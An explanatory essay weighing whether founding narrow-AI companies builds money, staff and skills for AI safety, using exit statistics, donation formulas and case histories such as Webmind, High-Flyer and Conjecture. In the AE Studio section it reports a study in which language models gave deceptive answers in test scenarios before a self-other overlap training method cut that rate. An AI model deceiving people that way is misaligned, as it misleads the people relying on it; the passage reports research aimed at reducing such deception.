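# Does founding successful narrow-AI companies build the money, people and skills that AI safety work needs?

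## The argument and the kinds of company it covers

Narrow AI is artificial intelligence built or sold for one kind of task, such as answering a business's telephone calls, matching job applicants to vacancies or predicting market prices. General AI, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), would handle most of the intellectual work people do, though definitions vary. *The case for AGI safety products*, a post by a member of the safety research organisation Apollo Research, puts the threshold at systems that can competently run research projects that would take a human expert six months or longer.

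A few frontier developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general models. Many more companies sell applications, and many of these build on a frontier developer's model and pay for each use. So "narrow" describes what a company sells and is trying to build, though the underlying technology may be quite general.

Some people who expect advanced AI to be dangerous argue that founding narrow-AI companies is a good way to prepare for it. A successful company gives its founders money, trained engineers and practical knowledge that they can later apply to AI safety.

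### What AI safety work spends money on

AI safety work is research, engineering and policy aimed at keeping increasingly capable AI from causing severe harm. Researchers test what models can do and are inclined to do (evaluations), attack them to find failures (red-teaming), try to work out what happens inside them (interpretability) and watch them in use (monitoring). Others draft rules and standards. The field is small, with an estimated two to three thousand people working full time, according to an interview with Dewi Erwan published by BlueDot Impact, an organisation that trains people for AI safety.

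The two costs that matter here are salaries and computing. Computing is the one that is growing, because researchers have begun to automate parts of the work, such as designing and running evaluations, and an automated pipeline can use as much computing as its owner can pay for. The Apollo author would not be surprised if computing became Apollo's largest budget item within a few years, and expects that $10 million to $100 million could be spent on computing for automated safety work in 2026 or 2027. Erwan, by contrast, thinks talent is the field's bottleneck. The disagreement matters to anyone thinking of founding a company, because a field short of computing can use a founder's money straight away. If skilled people are scarce, a founder who gives money but keeps five good engineers away from safety work for a decade may not help the field.

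### How a start-up turns into money

Founders start out owning all the shares in their company. To grow faster than its sales allow, the company sells new shares to investors in a series of funding rounds, and each round leaves the existing owners with a smaller percentage (dilution). In an example from the glossary of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2024), an investor offers $250,000 at a valuation of $1 million. The investor gets 25% of the company if the $1 million includes the new money and 20% if it doesn't.

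Suppose the founders keep 75% after that first round, and investors then buy a fifth of the company in each of three later rounds. The founders' share falls to 0.75 × 0.8³, or about 38%. Two founders with equal shares would hold about 19% each, and a $100 million sale would bring each roughly $19 million before tax, less their part of any stake promised to employees. Employees usually get their stake as stock options, which are rights to buy shares later at a price fixed in advance.

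Founders may receive less than that figure, and they may have to wait years for it. Investors typically hold preferred stock with a liquidation preference, a right to get their money back before the founders receive anything. If investors with this right have put in $30 million and the company sells for $25 million, the founders get nothing. Shares in a private company are also hard to sell before an exit (the sale of the company or its listing on a stock market), and the SEC notes that venture capital funds typically last at least ten years.

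Venture capital is investment in young companies in return for shares. US venture capital deals totaled about $215 billion across some 14,800 deals in 2024, according to the SEC. Most of the returns come from a small percentage of the investments, so funds look for companies that might become enormous. A company that earns a steady few million dollars a year disappoints them, even though that money would pay for several safety researchers.

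### The argument in five premises

The case for founding a narrow-AI company as preparation for safety work needs all of the following.

1. A narrow-AI company can succeed. Failure rates and the sizes of exits bear on this.
2. Success yields money, people and skills. The money depends on what founders still own at the exit. For people and skills, the evidence lies in what staff learned that they would not have learned elsewhere.
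3. The founders and staff can move these to safety work. Donations, kept and broken pledges and the later careers of employees show whether they do. Skills raise a technical question as well, that of transfer: whether what engineers learn on today's products still holds for much more capable systems.
4. The money, people and skills arrive in time. This sets the years between founding and exit against forecasts of when AI becomes dangerous.
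5. The harm done on the way is smaller than the gain. Here the evidence concerns how much such companies add to investment, demand and know-how in AI, and what becomes of their founders' intentions.

The first premise can be improbable for any one founder and still support the argument, because a donor or a movement that backs a hundred companies needs only a few to succeed. AE Studio, a consulting firm that also does safety research, wrote in *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups* (2024) that "most will fail, but the ones that succeed will be hugely impactful". ("Alignment" is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend.) A commenter on the essay pointed out that founders tend to adopt the risk appetite of an investor who holds many companies, even though they hold only one themselves.

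Timing looks like a harder problem. In their essay *AI Safety Needs Startups* (BlueDot Impact, March 2026), Josh Landes and Lysander Mawby find it plausible that less than a decade remains to prepare for transformative AI. Venture funds normally last at least that long, so someone who shares their forecast and founds a company today to give away the proceeds is betting on an unusually quick exit. A company can provide skills and working teams much sooner than money from an exit, so the shorter the forecast, the more the argument depends on people rather than money.

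The fifth premise has a hidden asymmetry, because large donations come only from companies that succeed, but a company can raise demand for AI, or train engineers who go on to capabilities work (work that makes AI systems able to do more), even if it never makes its founders rich. The gain also has to be more than the founders would otherwise have contributed, and people able to build a large company usually have other good options.

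Critics object that such companies may bring dangerous AI closer by contributing technical improvements, raising demand and attracting investment. AE Studio considers this effect negligible compared with existing spending on capabilities. Critics also object that commercial pressure may lead a company to present ordinary products as safety work or gradually give up its safety purpose.

### Who has made the case

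In 2023 Eric Ho, who had left the AI recruiting company he co-founded, drew up a list of for-profit ideas. Most were safety products, such as software for testing language models, red-teaming as a service, auditing, monitoring and interpretability tools. One was closer to an ordinary narrow-AI business. A company might automate a recruiter's first phone interview, or talk therapy, and do the safety research needed to make the product work. The maker of an automated interviewer has to be able to explain its decisions, especially where bias is a concern, and so has a commercial reason to study interpretability. Ho's condition was that the research must be critical to the product, and he thought the main difficulty would be finding a market where it was.

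In an essay the following year, AE Studio made the case in terms of three kinds of capital. Human capital is the skill of founders and employees. Organisational capital is teams that have already finished projects together and can respond to new problems. Financial capital comes first from investment that would never go to a charity, and later from employees of successful companies who become rich enough to invest or donate. AE Studio also argued that if the field will one day have to move billions of dollars, its members should practise now with thousands or millions. It recommended consulting work for people not yet ready to found anything, because consultants answer directly to clients and can learn from other people's mistakes.

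Landes and Mawby summarize the same point as "Success compounds". They argue that founders, early employees and investors in a successful company gain capital, credibility and influence, which they can put back into safety by starting new ventures, funding others or shaping policy. They note that the start-up Flapping Airplanes raised $180 million in one round, about what some of the largest AI safety grantmakers give out in a year. They also note that a non-profit depends on the changing views of a few grantmakers, while a company with a sound business can replace an investor who loses interest, and that only a company can offer its early staff shares. Their case depends on their stated assumption that such companies add people and resources to the field and do not simply hire from the non-profits.

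AE Studio and Mawby both have a stake in the conclusion. AE Studio uses its essay to recruit consultants and invite investors, and Mawby is building a safety company. That doesn't make them wrong, but they offer mostly reasoning and analogy, such as Volvo giving away its patent on the three-point seat belt. Neither essay reports how much past founders of AI companies donated or where their employees went.

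AE Studio and BlueDot recommend companies with safety as their purpose, but the broader claim covers narrow-AI companies in general. The case for founding a profitable call-answering service, for example, depends much more on the third premise, because the product itself has no connection to safety. This distinction came up in *What Makes an AI Startup "Net Positive" for Safety?*, a discussion that Jacques Thibodeau opened in April 2025. One commenter first condemned every for-profit company founded by safety-conscious people, then narrowed the charge to general-purpose frontier companies and judged useful narrow-AI companies with almost no chance of accelerating AGI "probably net positive". Another, replying to a similar point, said that it is easy for a company to do no harm and some good, but that this is not the same as making a substantial difference to safety. The argument for founding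 companies as preparation depends on their making that substantial difference.

### Three kinds of company

In the simplest version, the owners give away their gains, and the product can be anything that sells. Ambitious Impact (AIM), an incubator of charities, tried this with Founding to Give, a programme that was not limited to AI. It chose 38 founders from more than 3,000 applications to two cohorts, and they launched 24 start-ups. According to the School for Moral Ambition's *Ambitious Impact* page, each founder pledges at least half of any personal exit proceeds above $900,000. The partner with $19 million in the example above would therefore owe about $9 million. The money goes to "effective charities", which need not work on AI. In 2026 AIM decided not to run another cohort for now. It still thinks the path is promising, but only for unusually well-suited founders who build "on the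 frontiers of AI", in a programme of hundreds of companies a year designed around large exits. If AIM is right, the founders most likely to have a lot to give are working where the acceleration objection is strongest.

A company can also fund in-house safety research with earnings from its other products, as AE Studio does. This arrangement is called cross-subsidy. The research doesn't have to wait for an exit, which eases the timing problem, and a modest, steady profit is enough to support it. But the research continually competes for staff and cash with the product that keeps the company in business. Ho tried to remove that competition by choosing a product that depends on the research, an automated interviewer.

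Other companies sell products that are themselves safety tools. The Apollo author defines these products as ones that meaningfully increase the safety of AGI and also make a profit, and gives as examples Goodfire (interpretability), Irregular (AI and computer security), Gray Swan (red-teaming and security) and the AI Underwriting Company (standards and insurance). Apollo itself now builds tools for monitoring AI systems that write code. The argument for these companies doesn't rely on donations, since each sale puts a safety tool to use, but it does depend on technical transfer. The author calls this assumption load-bearing and accepts that where transfer is too low, turning research into a product is more a distraction than a help. Ralston, who invests in such companies as founder of the Safe AI Fund, concedes in *How profits can drive AI safety* that purely profit-driven solutions are unlikely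 to deal with the gravest dangers, including misaligned systems. The idea has still attracted investors. LessWrong's *ai safety and entrepreneurship* page lists about ten, along with about a dozen incubators and residencies open to such founders.

Frontier developers fit none of these descriptions. They also make people rich, employ safety researchers and in some cases began with safety as a stated purpose. Their history is therefore a useful comparison, particularly for what newly wealthy staff do with their money and how a founding purpose holds up under competition. But a frontier developer earns its income by making general models more capable, so acceleration is its business rather than a possible side effect, as it is for a call-answering company. This makes the fifth premise a different and much larger question. The fortunes made at Anthropic or OpenAI also do not show that a company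 selling one application could produce anything similar.

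## Paying for research out of a company's own products

People tried to fund the building of general AI by cross-subsidy as early as 1998, so there is a record to look at.

### From sales to a research budget

A hypothetical consulting firm has sales of $20 million a year and no lenders or outside shareholders to pay. Salaries, offices, computing and tax cost it $17 million. It puts half of the remaining $3 million back into the business, to hire salespeople and build a reserve for a bad year. The other $1.5 million pays for about six researchers, at $250,000 each for salary and computing.

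The research budget R is what remains of sales S after the costs of earning them (C), spending on growth and reserves (G) and whatever investors and lenders claim (I), so R = S − C − G − I. Because research is funded last, its budget swings far more than sales do. If this firm's sales fall by 10% and it can't cut costs straight away, the $3 million left after costs becomes $1 million. Growth spending alone would use that up, leaving no budget for the six researchers. If sales rise by 10% at the same cost, the research budget more than doubles, to $3.5 million.

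The simplest failure is that the product never makes a profit. Even a profitable company can end up with no research budget if a competitor forces it to spend more on growth, or if shareholders who invested hoping for an enormous exit want the $1.5 million spent on sales instead.

The formula leaves out two other problems. When the product and the research need the same engineers, the product tends to get them, because a late delivery to a customer costs the company money that month, while nobody will notice the effects of a late experiment that year. Managers also find it easiest to defend research that improves the product, so a team may slowly drift away from what it set out to study, even if nobody cuts its budget.

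### Research on investors' money

Venture capital avoids the first difficulty because the money arrives before the first sale. The hypothetical consulting firm would need almost seven years to put $10 million into research, while a start-up can raise that sum in one round and spend it in two years. The difference matters a good deal to someone who expects dangerous AI within a decade.

A company that relies on venture capital has limited time before it must raise more. If it has $10 million in the bank and loses $400,000 a month, it will run out in 25 months, and it has to start looking for money well before then. It then has to give new investors a reason to expect a large return. A venture fund has backers of its own to repay, so it can support research only as a step towards a product. The owner of a profitable firm can pay for research that will never earn anything, for as long as the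 firm can afford it.

Landes and Mawby, in their essay for BlueDot Impact, put the venture capital available to AI in 2025 at about $190 billion. This closely matches the figure in Bloomberg Law's *AI Is Dominating 2025 VC Investing, Pulling in $192.7 Billion* (2025), but that figure, from the data company PitchBook, runs only to the beginning of October. PitchBook's full-year figures, in GamesBeat's *Global VC deals grew in 2025, thanks to AI investments*, are $512 billion of deals worldwide with 52.7% of the value in AI, or about $270 billion, so the essay's figure is if anything too low.

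An ordinary founder could have raised very little of this money, though. Most of the $192.7 billion went to established companies, and Bloomberg Law names Anthropic and xAI, both frontier developers. NVCA (2026), the American venture capital association, describes an AI market of roughly $220 billion dominated by a small number of very large rounds, with much of the money coming from corporations and sovereign wealth funds. According to PitchBook and NVCA's *Q4 2025 PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026), half of all venture money in 2025 went into 0.05% of the deals, which is seven or eight companies if there were about as many US deals as the year before.

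Even if nine-tenths of the AI money had gone to giant companies, the remaining $27 billion would still be far more than individual grantmakers give out, which is something like $180 million a year each. In the LessWrong comments on *AI Safety Needs Startups*, the essay's defender cites estimates that capabilities work receives about 250 times as much funding as safety work.

Investors will sometimes pay for years of research on the strength of an idea, but it is harder to say what kinds of research they will pay for. Flapping Airplanes, the start-up that Landes and Mawby use as their example, does research and has no product yet. The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* describes its aim as AI that learns from far less data than current models need, with uses in robotics, retail and science to follow. In GV's *Better Wings*, one of its investors explains the investment as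 backing a brilliant team that will challenge the field's belief in ever larger models. The company's work is capabilities research. If it succeeds, its owners will have a cheaper way to make powerful AI, which has obvious buyers.

Safety research also needs a buyer. Ralston argues that safety creates trust and trust creates markets, citing air travel, where an estimated five billion passengers board planes in a year. The analogy works best when the customer is the person at risk, since airline passengers would stop buying tickets if planes crashed often. But much of the harm that AI safety researchers worry about would fall on people who never bought anything from the company responsible, and Landes and Mawby themselves write that markets are terrible at pricing safety. They accept that safety products can be hard to sell, and treat the size of the market as something founders can test.

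BlueDot, whose training has no obvious buyer, gets at least some of its money from grants. Good Ventures lists a grant to BlueDot of $25.6 million over three years, recommended by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy.

Five companies show how these two ways of paying for research turn out. Three of them, Webmind, Smart Action and High-Flyer, paid for capabilities research because their founders wanted to build general AI. Their histories help show whether a product can sustain a research programme, but give no evidence that this makes AI safer. The other two, AE Studio and Conjecture, paid for safety research.

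### Webmind: a product that nobody would believe in

Ben Goertzel, a mathematician and cognitive scientist, wanted to create and sell the world's first truly intelligent computer program. He described the attempt in *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (Goertzel, 2001), an essay he wrote a week after his company closed. He and five co-founders got their first money early in 1998, from the family of Lisa Pazer, a co-founder who had been a market analyst on Wall Street. It was enough for a few months. They knew the program, called the AI Engine, might take longer to build, so they planned to earn money from an easier project, using pieces of the unfinished program to read the news and predict the financial markets.

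By Goertzel's account, the predictor did well in tests but was almost impossible to sell. The market was full of frauds and of clever people who had fooled themselves, and he could convince hardly anyone that a prediction system really worked. Prospective clients seemed fascinated but didn't pay. Near the end, the company got a small fund trading on its predictions.

In early 1999 it began to sort messages from financial discussion boards, and this grew into a general tool for classifying documents. During 2000 the tool gained a few customers, including the US office of a large Swiss bank and some internet companies.

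Meanwhile, the products had drifted away from the research. Goertzel, Wang and colleagues write in *Digital Intuition* that the company assumed in 1998 that it would build its products directly on the AI Engine. A year later, the engineers had found that a simpler system could predict markets and that simpler, more easily tuned methods could classify text reasonably well. The products still used tools from the engine's code, but they didn't need a thinking machine, and the engine was far from ready to run inside them. Its first complete version, at the start of 2001, was hundreds of times too slow for anyone to teach it seriously.

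Webmind had 130 staff at its largest. In March 2001 about 45 people worked on the engine, and their work brought in no revenue. When Andrew Siciliano, a former head of foreign exchange at the bank UBS, became chief executive, the company, then called Intelligenesis, announced that it would concentrate its products on finance while maintaining "the core AI development". In effect, it planned to fund AI research from its finance products, but it had no surplus to do so.

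Investors paid for the research instead. An article in the *Wall Street Journal* brought in money from wealthy readers. A friend made a loan when the company was close to bankruptcy, a small Chicago venture firm invested early in 1999, and after that Siciliano and his circle kept the company going. More than once, the money reached the bank only a couple of hours before the payroll cheques went out. Goertzel says one of the Chicago partners pitched the company to others as the best cocktail party investment they would ever see, because they would have a good story even if it turned out to be a swindle. He gives no total for what investors put in.

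This worked until the internet boom ended. In the summer of 2000 an overseas media company agreed to invest, then pulled out at the last minute after eight months of negotiation. By then many of the internet companies that had shown interest in Webmind's products were laying off staff. Part of a replacement funding round fell through after a scandal about one of its investors, and Webmind's growing debts put off the other investors, because their money would have gone to existing creditors. The company closed on 2 April 2001. When Webmind announced that bankruptcy was extremely likely, it still gave mid-2002 as the date for finishing the engine.

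Goertzel puts some of this down to luck. He also blames the company's failure to find an easily marketed product and its lack of a process for turning research code into products, which left dozens of the engine's abilities unused. Its scientists spent weeks or months working on each customer's data before anyone thought to charge for that work. He came to think that nobody can run creative research like a business. He would have liked five years of funding at the start, as companies that design new chips sometimes get.

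His account is candid, but he wrote it while still trying to raise money and was sure the engine was three-quarters finished. It never became the machine he described. Five years of funding might have produced a better-engineered program that still didn't think.

A company set up to fund research can easily cost more than the research. After the collapse, Goertzel and his colleagues set up the Real AI Institute (2001), which asked for $500,000 in donations to cover a year's living expenses for a core team of two scientists and a dozen software staff, or about $36,000 each. The budget was this low partly because the team no longer had a sales force, a New York office or a line of products to support.

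By June, Goertzel was looking for investors in another company, which would apply the Webmind technology to data about genes and proteins. He made the pitch in *Cognitive Bioscience* (2001), an email to people he had met at a conference.

### Smart Action: a product that reshaped the research

Peter Voss had more business experience when he started. Lifeboat Foundation's *Peter Voss* records that he took a computer company public in 1987, when it had a staff of 400, and sold it in 1992. He then spent years studying intelligence before founding Adaptive AI in 2002 to build a general "intelligence engine". In 2008 he launched Smart Action to sell the resulting technology as a service that automatically answered companies' telephone calls.

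In this case the product did run on the research, and it found customers. Voss described this in an Emerj interview, *Commercial AGI is a Catch 22?*, but by then he had concluded that success was part of the problem. "There are tremendous commercial pressures to make your AI narrow", he said, because writing human knowledge into the system by hand always gets good results more quickly and cheaply.

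Suppose a customer wants its refund calls answered by the end of the month. The engineers could improve the engine until it can learn about refunds from conversation, which may take a year and may not work, or they could write out the rules for refunds in a week. Writing the rules is the right decision for that customer and for the next one, but after a hundred customers the company has a hundred sets of rules and an engine that is no more general than before.

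Voss responded by separating the research from the commercial business. He ran Smart Action until 2013, then started AGI Innovations to develop the next engine. Emerj reports that he funded it with the success of the commercial business, so a narrow product did pay for research into general AI, though neither account gives a sum. The research led to a prototype of a personal assistant, Aigo. In 2017, fifteen years after starting Adaptive AI, Voss founded a company to sell Aigo, and was again running a business built on an engine he still hoped to make general.

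Webmind and Smart Action show that a company funding research from its products faces an awkward choice. Research that the product doesn't use is a pure cost and the first thing cut in a bad year, but customers' needs begin to steer any research that the product does use. Eric Ho proposes choosing a product that can't work without safety research, so that this steering does no harm. But a safety team inside a call-answering company would face the same decision as Voss's engineers, because a filter that blocks an embarrassing answer is much quicker to build than an explanation of why the model gave it.

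### High-Flyer: trading profits become a frontier developer

High-Flyer, a Chinese investment fund that trades by mathematical models, had the same product idea as Webmind: predicting markets with machine learning. Liang Wenfeng and friends from university founded it in the mid-2010s. High-Flyer traded its clients' money for fees instead of trying to sell them a predictor, so it only had to show them results.

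A business like this can produce a large surplus with few people. A fund that manages 50 billion yuan (roughly $7 billion) and charges 1% a year collects 500 million yuan in annual fees, before any share of the trading gains, but it doesn't need ten times the staff of a fund that manages 5 billion.

The fund bought a great deal of computing power for its trading models. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC*, a 2024 paper by its engineers, describes a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. High-Flyer began building the cluster in 2021, at a reported cost of about 1 billion yuan, before the United States restricted sales of these chips to China in October 2022. In April 2023 the fund announced a research group for general AI, and in July it turned the group into a separate company, DeepSeek. Liang could go ahead without venture investors. He told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr that year that they had been reluctant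 because they wanted to see a product and an exit sooner than research could offer.

DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, and its R1 model, released in January 2025, came close to the best American models of the time on many tests. The technical report on V3 puts the cost of training at $5.6 million, on 2,048 chips, excluding earlier research and experiments. Many newspapers repeated that figure as if it covered everything. The excluded costs matter most for cross-subsidy, because a fund with a profitable business had been paying for the years of salaries and thousands of chips it took to learn how to train a model so cheaply.

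This is the clearest success of the five, but it should also worry supporters of the argument most. Owners can spend a company's surplus on whatever they want, and in this case a narrow-AI company's surplus paid for a new frontier developer.

### AE Studio: consulting pays for alignment research

AE Studio applies the same arrangement to safety on a much smaller scale. The firm has well over a hundred people, builds software for ordinary clients, and grew on its own earnings without venture capital. In *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups*, it described the work it offered new consultants as "mostly-not-alignment-yet".

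Consulting suits this purpose partly because clients pay for work as it is done, so the firm doesn't need years of investment before it earns anything. The firm can also put consultants on research between clients at almost no extra cost, since it has to pay their salaries anyway. But if clients would pay $225,000 a year for a consultant's time, the firm gives up that much revenue for every year she spends on research, whatever her salary is. Using consultants for research is therefore cheapest when business is slow, which is also when the firm has the least profit to pay its full-time researchers.

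AE Studio has also produced information about the field by surveying more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers. Most thought the field was not on track to solve alignment. About 70% disagreed that researchers should avoid alignment work that might also advance capabilities, a result that supports AE Studio's own position.

Its best-known technical work is on what it calls self-other overlap. In a 2024 paper, *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Marc Carauleanu and colleagues trained language models to have more similar internal activity when processing statements about themselves and about others. The idea is that to deceive, a system has to represent another's view as different from its own. The team then gave the models short text scenarios in which a model could mislead someone who meant to steal. The share of deceptive answers fell from about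 74% to 17% in the smallest of three models, and from 100% to under 3% in the largest.

Those effects are large, and they came from an approach that few other groups were trying. AE Studio says its independence is meant to support such work. But the scenarios are simple, and a model may learn to answer such questions honestly without becoming honest in general. Finding out which has happened would take much more work, on stronger models and in realistic settings.

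AE Studio, which now funds research through its consulting, hopes to switch the consulting itself to alignment work as demand for that work grows, and to launch start-ups from within the firm. If clients were paying for the safety work, they would no longer compete with researchers, but the research would then depend on what clients want, which at present it doesn't.

### Conjecture: safety research on venture capital

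Conjecture set out to do alignment research as a venture-backed company. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded it in London in late 2021. In 2022 it received roughly $10 million, mostly from commercial investors, including former GitHub chief executive Nat Friedman, the founders of the payments company Stripe, and Sam Bankman-Fried. It grew from four employees to at least 22 by mid-2023. These details come from *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* (2023), written by two anonymous critics, one of them a technical safety researcher.

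At an assumed $200,000 each, 22 staff cost $4.4 million a year, so $10 million would last a little over two years even with no spending on computing. Conjecture needed something to sell, or at least to show. Early in 2023 it released Verbalize, a paid service that turns speech into text. The critics found Verbalize easy to use but thought it no more powerful than Whisper, a model anyone could already download for free. Verbalize had no connection with alignment research, so if it had earned money, it would have contributed only funding to that research. The critics also estimated that a third of the staff, or about seven people, were working on products while the company's research was changing direction.

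Conjecture's research began with interpretability and conceptual questions about language models. One widely read piece described these models as simulators, which can imitate many characters without being any of them. In November 2022 the company moved to what it calls cognitive emulation, an attempt to build limited AI systems that reason in humanlike steps that people can follow. Many of the interpretability researchers left after the change.

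The critics judged most of the published research to be below the standard of an average machine-learning conference paper. They thought the company had grown too fast before it had promising results, and had no clear plan for balancing profit against safety. They also cited an unnamed experienced researcher who recalled Leahy saying that he would tell investors the company was very interested in making products, when its main focus was safety.

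Outsiders can't check that story, so it deserves limited weight. But the founder of a company like this does have to talk both to investors, who want to hear about products, and to the researchers the company hires, who want to hear that products are a means to an end.

Conjecture saw the critique in draft, and its response appeared with the published post. In an earlier retrospective on its first months, it had admitted putting too much into the simulators piece and readily acknowledged that its team was young and inexperienced. But it thought it had spent too much effort on polish, whereas its critics found many of the posts hard to follow.

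The critics may also have judged too early. The work they mention includes a post on sparse autoencoders, a technique for breaking a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. Other groups, including Anthropic, later used the technique on a large scale. Conjecture was one of several teams exploring the idea, and its lead researcher on it had left by the time of the critique. Still, the venture money had paid for some safety research that proved useful, even though the company didn't keep the people who did it.

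### What the successful cases had in common

High-Flyer and AE Studio had a working business before they had a research programme, whereas Webmind and Conjecture hired researchers first and then had to find a product before the money ran out. A product chosen under that pressure is unlikely to be the best available, and both companies ended up in crowded markets where buyers couldn't easily tell that their product was better, or found a free alternative good enough. Voss falls in between. He did years of research before he sold anything, and the money started going back into general research only after he had set up a separate company to receive it.

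Control also mattered. Liang could decide to spend a fund's profits on general AI when venture investors hesitated, and AE Studio has no outside shareholders to persuade. At Webmind, Siciliano's friends and the overseas media company could each decide whether the company survived another month. This is a reason to stay small and keep the shares, which conflicts with the advice to use venture capital because it is plentiful.

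In the successful cases, the business and the research also shared equipment and people without having to share a goal. High-Flyer's chips could train a trading model or a language model. AE Studio's engineers can write software for a client one month and run an experiment the next. At Smart Action, however, the business and the research shared the same engine, so each customer's demands directly shaped the software that was supposed to become general.

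These five companies are a small sample, and they are the ones people have written about. Small firms that quietly paid for a researcher or two, or that meant to but never had the profits, have left little trace. Webmind would probably have failed in the dot-com crash even with a better product. Goertzel pointed out that slow research alone need not make a company fail. Cycorp's attempt to write down common-sense knowledge for computers had been going since 1984 with little to sell, and he couldn't explain how it had stayed funded.

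The remaining difficulty for safety work is the amount of money it needs. The hypothetical consulting firm puts 7.5% of its sales into research, which is generous. At that rate, a company needs sales of about $133 million a year to provide $10 million, the low end of the Apollo author's estimate for computing. The high end, $100 million, would take about $1.3 billion in sales. A good consultancy can support a team of researchers with unusual ideas for many years, but a founder who wants to pay for large-scale computing needs something closer to High-Flyer, and very few businesses are like that.

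## How much money a founder can expect to give

Selling a company can bring its founder more money in a day than she could have taken out of its profits in twenty years. People who recommend founding a company in order to give usually have a sum like this in mind. To estimate how much she can give, one has to subtract the money that goes elsewhere at every step between the founding and the gift.

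### From founding to donation

For one founder, the expected amount that reaches AI safety work in time to be useful is

D = p × V × s × (1 − t) × g × a × (1 − h)^T

where

- p is the chance that the company has an exit that pays its founders anything
- V is the value of the company at that exit
- s is the founder's own share of that value after dilution
- t is the tax rate on her gain
- g is the fraction of the remaining money she actually gives, which may be less than she promised
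- a is the fraction of her giving that goes to AI safety
- h is the chance, in each year, that it becomes too late for the money to help
- T is the number of years from founding to gift

The founder in the earlier example gets $19 million for her 19% of a company that sells for $100 million. Tax at 20% leaves $15.2 million. If she gives half of that to AI safety, the gift is $7.6 million. If she gives it eight years after the founding and h is 10%, the chance that it comes in time is 0.9^8, or 43%, which reduces its expected value to about $3.3 million. This assumes that the sale happens. If she has only a 16% chance of getting anything, the expected value falls to about $520,000.

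The $100 million figure was arbitrary, though. A proper estimate would average over all founders' outcomes, including the rare exits worth billions.

### What founders have received

In *The Burden of the Nondiversifiable Risk of Entrepreneurship*, Hall and Woodward (2010) studied American founders backed by venture capital over about twenty years. They compared each founder's low salary and share of the company at exit with what the same person would have earned in a safe job. The founders got an average of $5.8 million at exit, but almost three quarters of them got nothing.

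A newer and much larger dataset suggests the odds are worse. *Dilution vs. Risk Taking* (Azevedo, Scheuer and colleagues, 2025), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, covers about 96,000 American venture-backed companies founded between 1987 and 2021. Half were still operating. For the others, the team assumed that the founders together owned 80% before the first recorded funding round, and reduced that share at each round according to how much new money came in. The team used stock-market filings to see how co-founders typically divided their remaining share.

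The average founder received $7.2 million after tax, in 2025 dollars, but 84% received nothing. In 74% of cases, none of a company's founders received anything, because the company failed or because investors had first claim on the proceeds of a disappointing sale. When there was money for founders, each founder had a 38% chance of no longer holding any shares. Only 16% of founders (0.26 × 0.62) therefore received a payoff.

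The 84% may be slightly too high, because Azevedo and colleagues count founders who left early as getting nothing. That is about right for Ronald Wayne, who sold his stake in Apple for $800, but most of Facebook's five founders left before its stock-market listing and still became very rich. But the databases tend to miss companies that failed quietly, which makes founding look better than it is.

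It is safer to start from the measured payoff per founder, which already combines p, V and s, than to fill in the formula with the average of each term. In the same data, 41% of exits were worth something, those exits averaged $258 million, and founders together held an average of 36%. With two founders and 20% tax, multiplying these averages gives about $15 million each, twice the true average. One reason is that 36% is probably too high, because some funding rounds are missing from the records. Another is probably that founders of the biggest companies have usually been through the most funding rounds, so they own smaller shares of the largest exits.

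The two studies' averages may be closer than they look. The essayist Brian Tomasik notes in *Calculator for Expected Utility of Founding a Startup* that the older figures are in 2006 dollars, and $5.8 million then is worth roughly $9 million now. He also says Woodward told him they were before tax. If so, the older average nearly matches the newer one, which is $9 million before tax. But according to Azevedo and colleagues, the older calculations already deduct capital gains tax at 25%, in which case founders have done noticeably worse in the newer data.

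Neither average is very stable, because a few very large payoffs supply most of the money. In the newer data, the top 2% of founders received 80% of it. Above $100 million, doubling the size of a payoff roughly halves the number of founders who reach it. Founders who get between $1 billion and $2 billion therefore add about as much to the average as the far more numerous founders who get between $100 million and $200 million. Including or missing a handful of founders can change the average by millions of dollars.

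These are also averages for venture-backed companies in general. Most of the companies in the older study were in information technology and biotechnology, and the newer one includes no companies founded after 2021, before the wave of start-ups built on large language models. Companies from that wave may sell sooner and for more. They may also fail at the same time if investors lose interest in AI.

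### A worked example

Suppose a founder has venture backing, expects the older average of $5.8 million, and will give half of it to AI safety after eight years. If each year brings a 10% chance that the money comes too late, the expected useful donation is

$5.8 million × 0.5 × 0.9^8 = about $1.25 million.

At 25% a year, 0.75^8 is only 10%, and the result is about $0.3 million. Both figures are before tax, if Woodward's description is right. They already account for the chance of success, because the $5.8 million includes all the founders who got nothing.

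With the newer average of $7.2 million after tax, the results are $1.55 million and $0.36 million. Tomasik points out that a founder who gives shares directly to a charity can often avoid tax on them. Half of her payoff would then be $4.5 million before tax instead of $3.6 million after tax, which would raise both results by a quarter.

These estimates apply only to people who have already raised venture capital. Tomasik guesses that a strong candidate has a 30% chance of raising it on each attempt and needs 18 months per attempt. Ryan Carey had earlier estimated the chance at 0.2% to 4%, which Tomasik thinks is too low. If Tomasik's guess is right, someone who keeps trying will take five years on average to get the first investment, and the discount for lateness applies to those years too. If the eight years start only after that investment, the $1.55 million falls to about $0.9 million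 and the $0.36 million to less than $0.1 million.

### How quickly the money loses its value

Two estimates determine the discount: how long the founder will have to wait, and how long money can still make a difference.

Eight years is a fairly optimistic wait. In the newer data, companies that went public took an average of 7.2 years from founding, and those that were acquired took 7.7. But these averages leave out the many companies still waiting to exit. When Azevedo and colleagues corrected for this, they found that about 6.4% of companies exit or shut down each year, which implies an average life of 15.6 years. At that rate, only about 40% would exit or shut down within eight years.

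The yearly chance that money stops being useful, h, is easier to judge as a date. For a company founded in late 2026, an h of 10% means even odds that money has stopped being useful after about six and a half years, in 2033. An h of 25% means even odds after less than two and a half years, in early 2029. Landes and Mawby's "less than a decade", read as even odds within ten years, gives an h of about 7%, which raises the founder's $1.55 million to about $2 million. An h of 10% suits someone who expects money to stop being useful somewhat sooner than that, and 25% suits someone who thinks the decisive period has nearly begun.

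A donation could come too late even without a catastrophe, because AI systems might be doing nearly all safety research by then, or other donors might have already paid for everything worth funding. The discount treats a donation as fully useful until the day it becomes useless, but its value could rise for a while first. If automated safety research can use as much computing as the Apollo author expects, a million dollars might buy more useful work shortly before the deadline than it does today.

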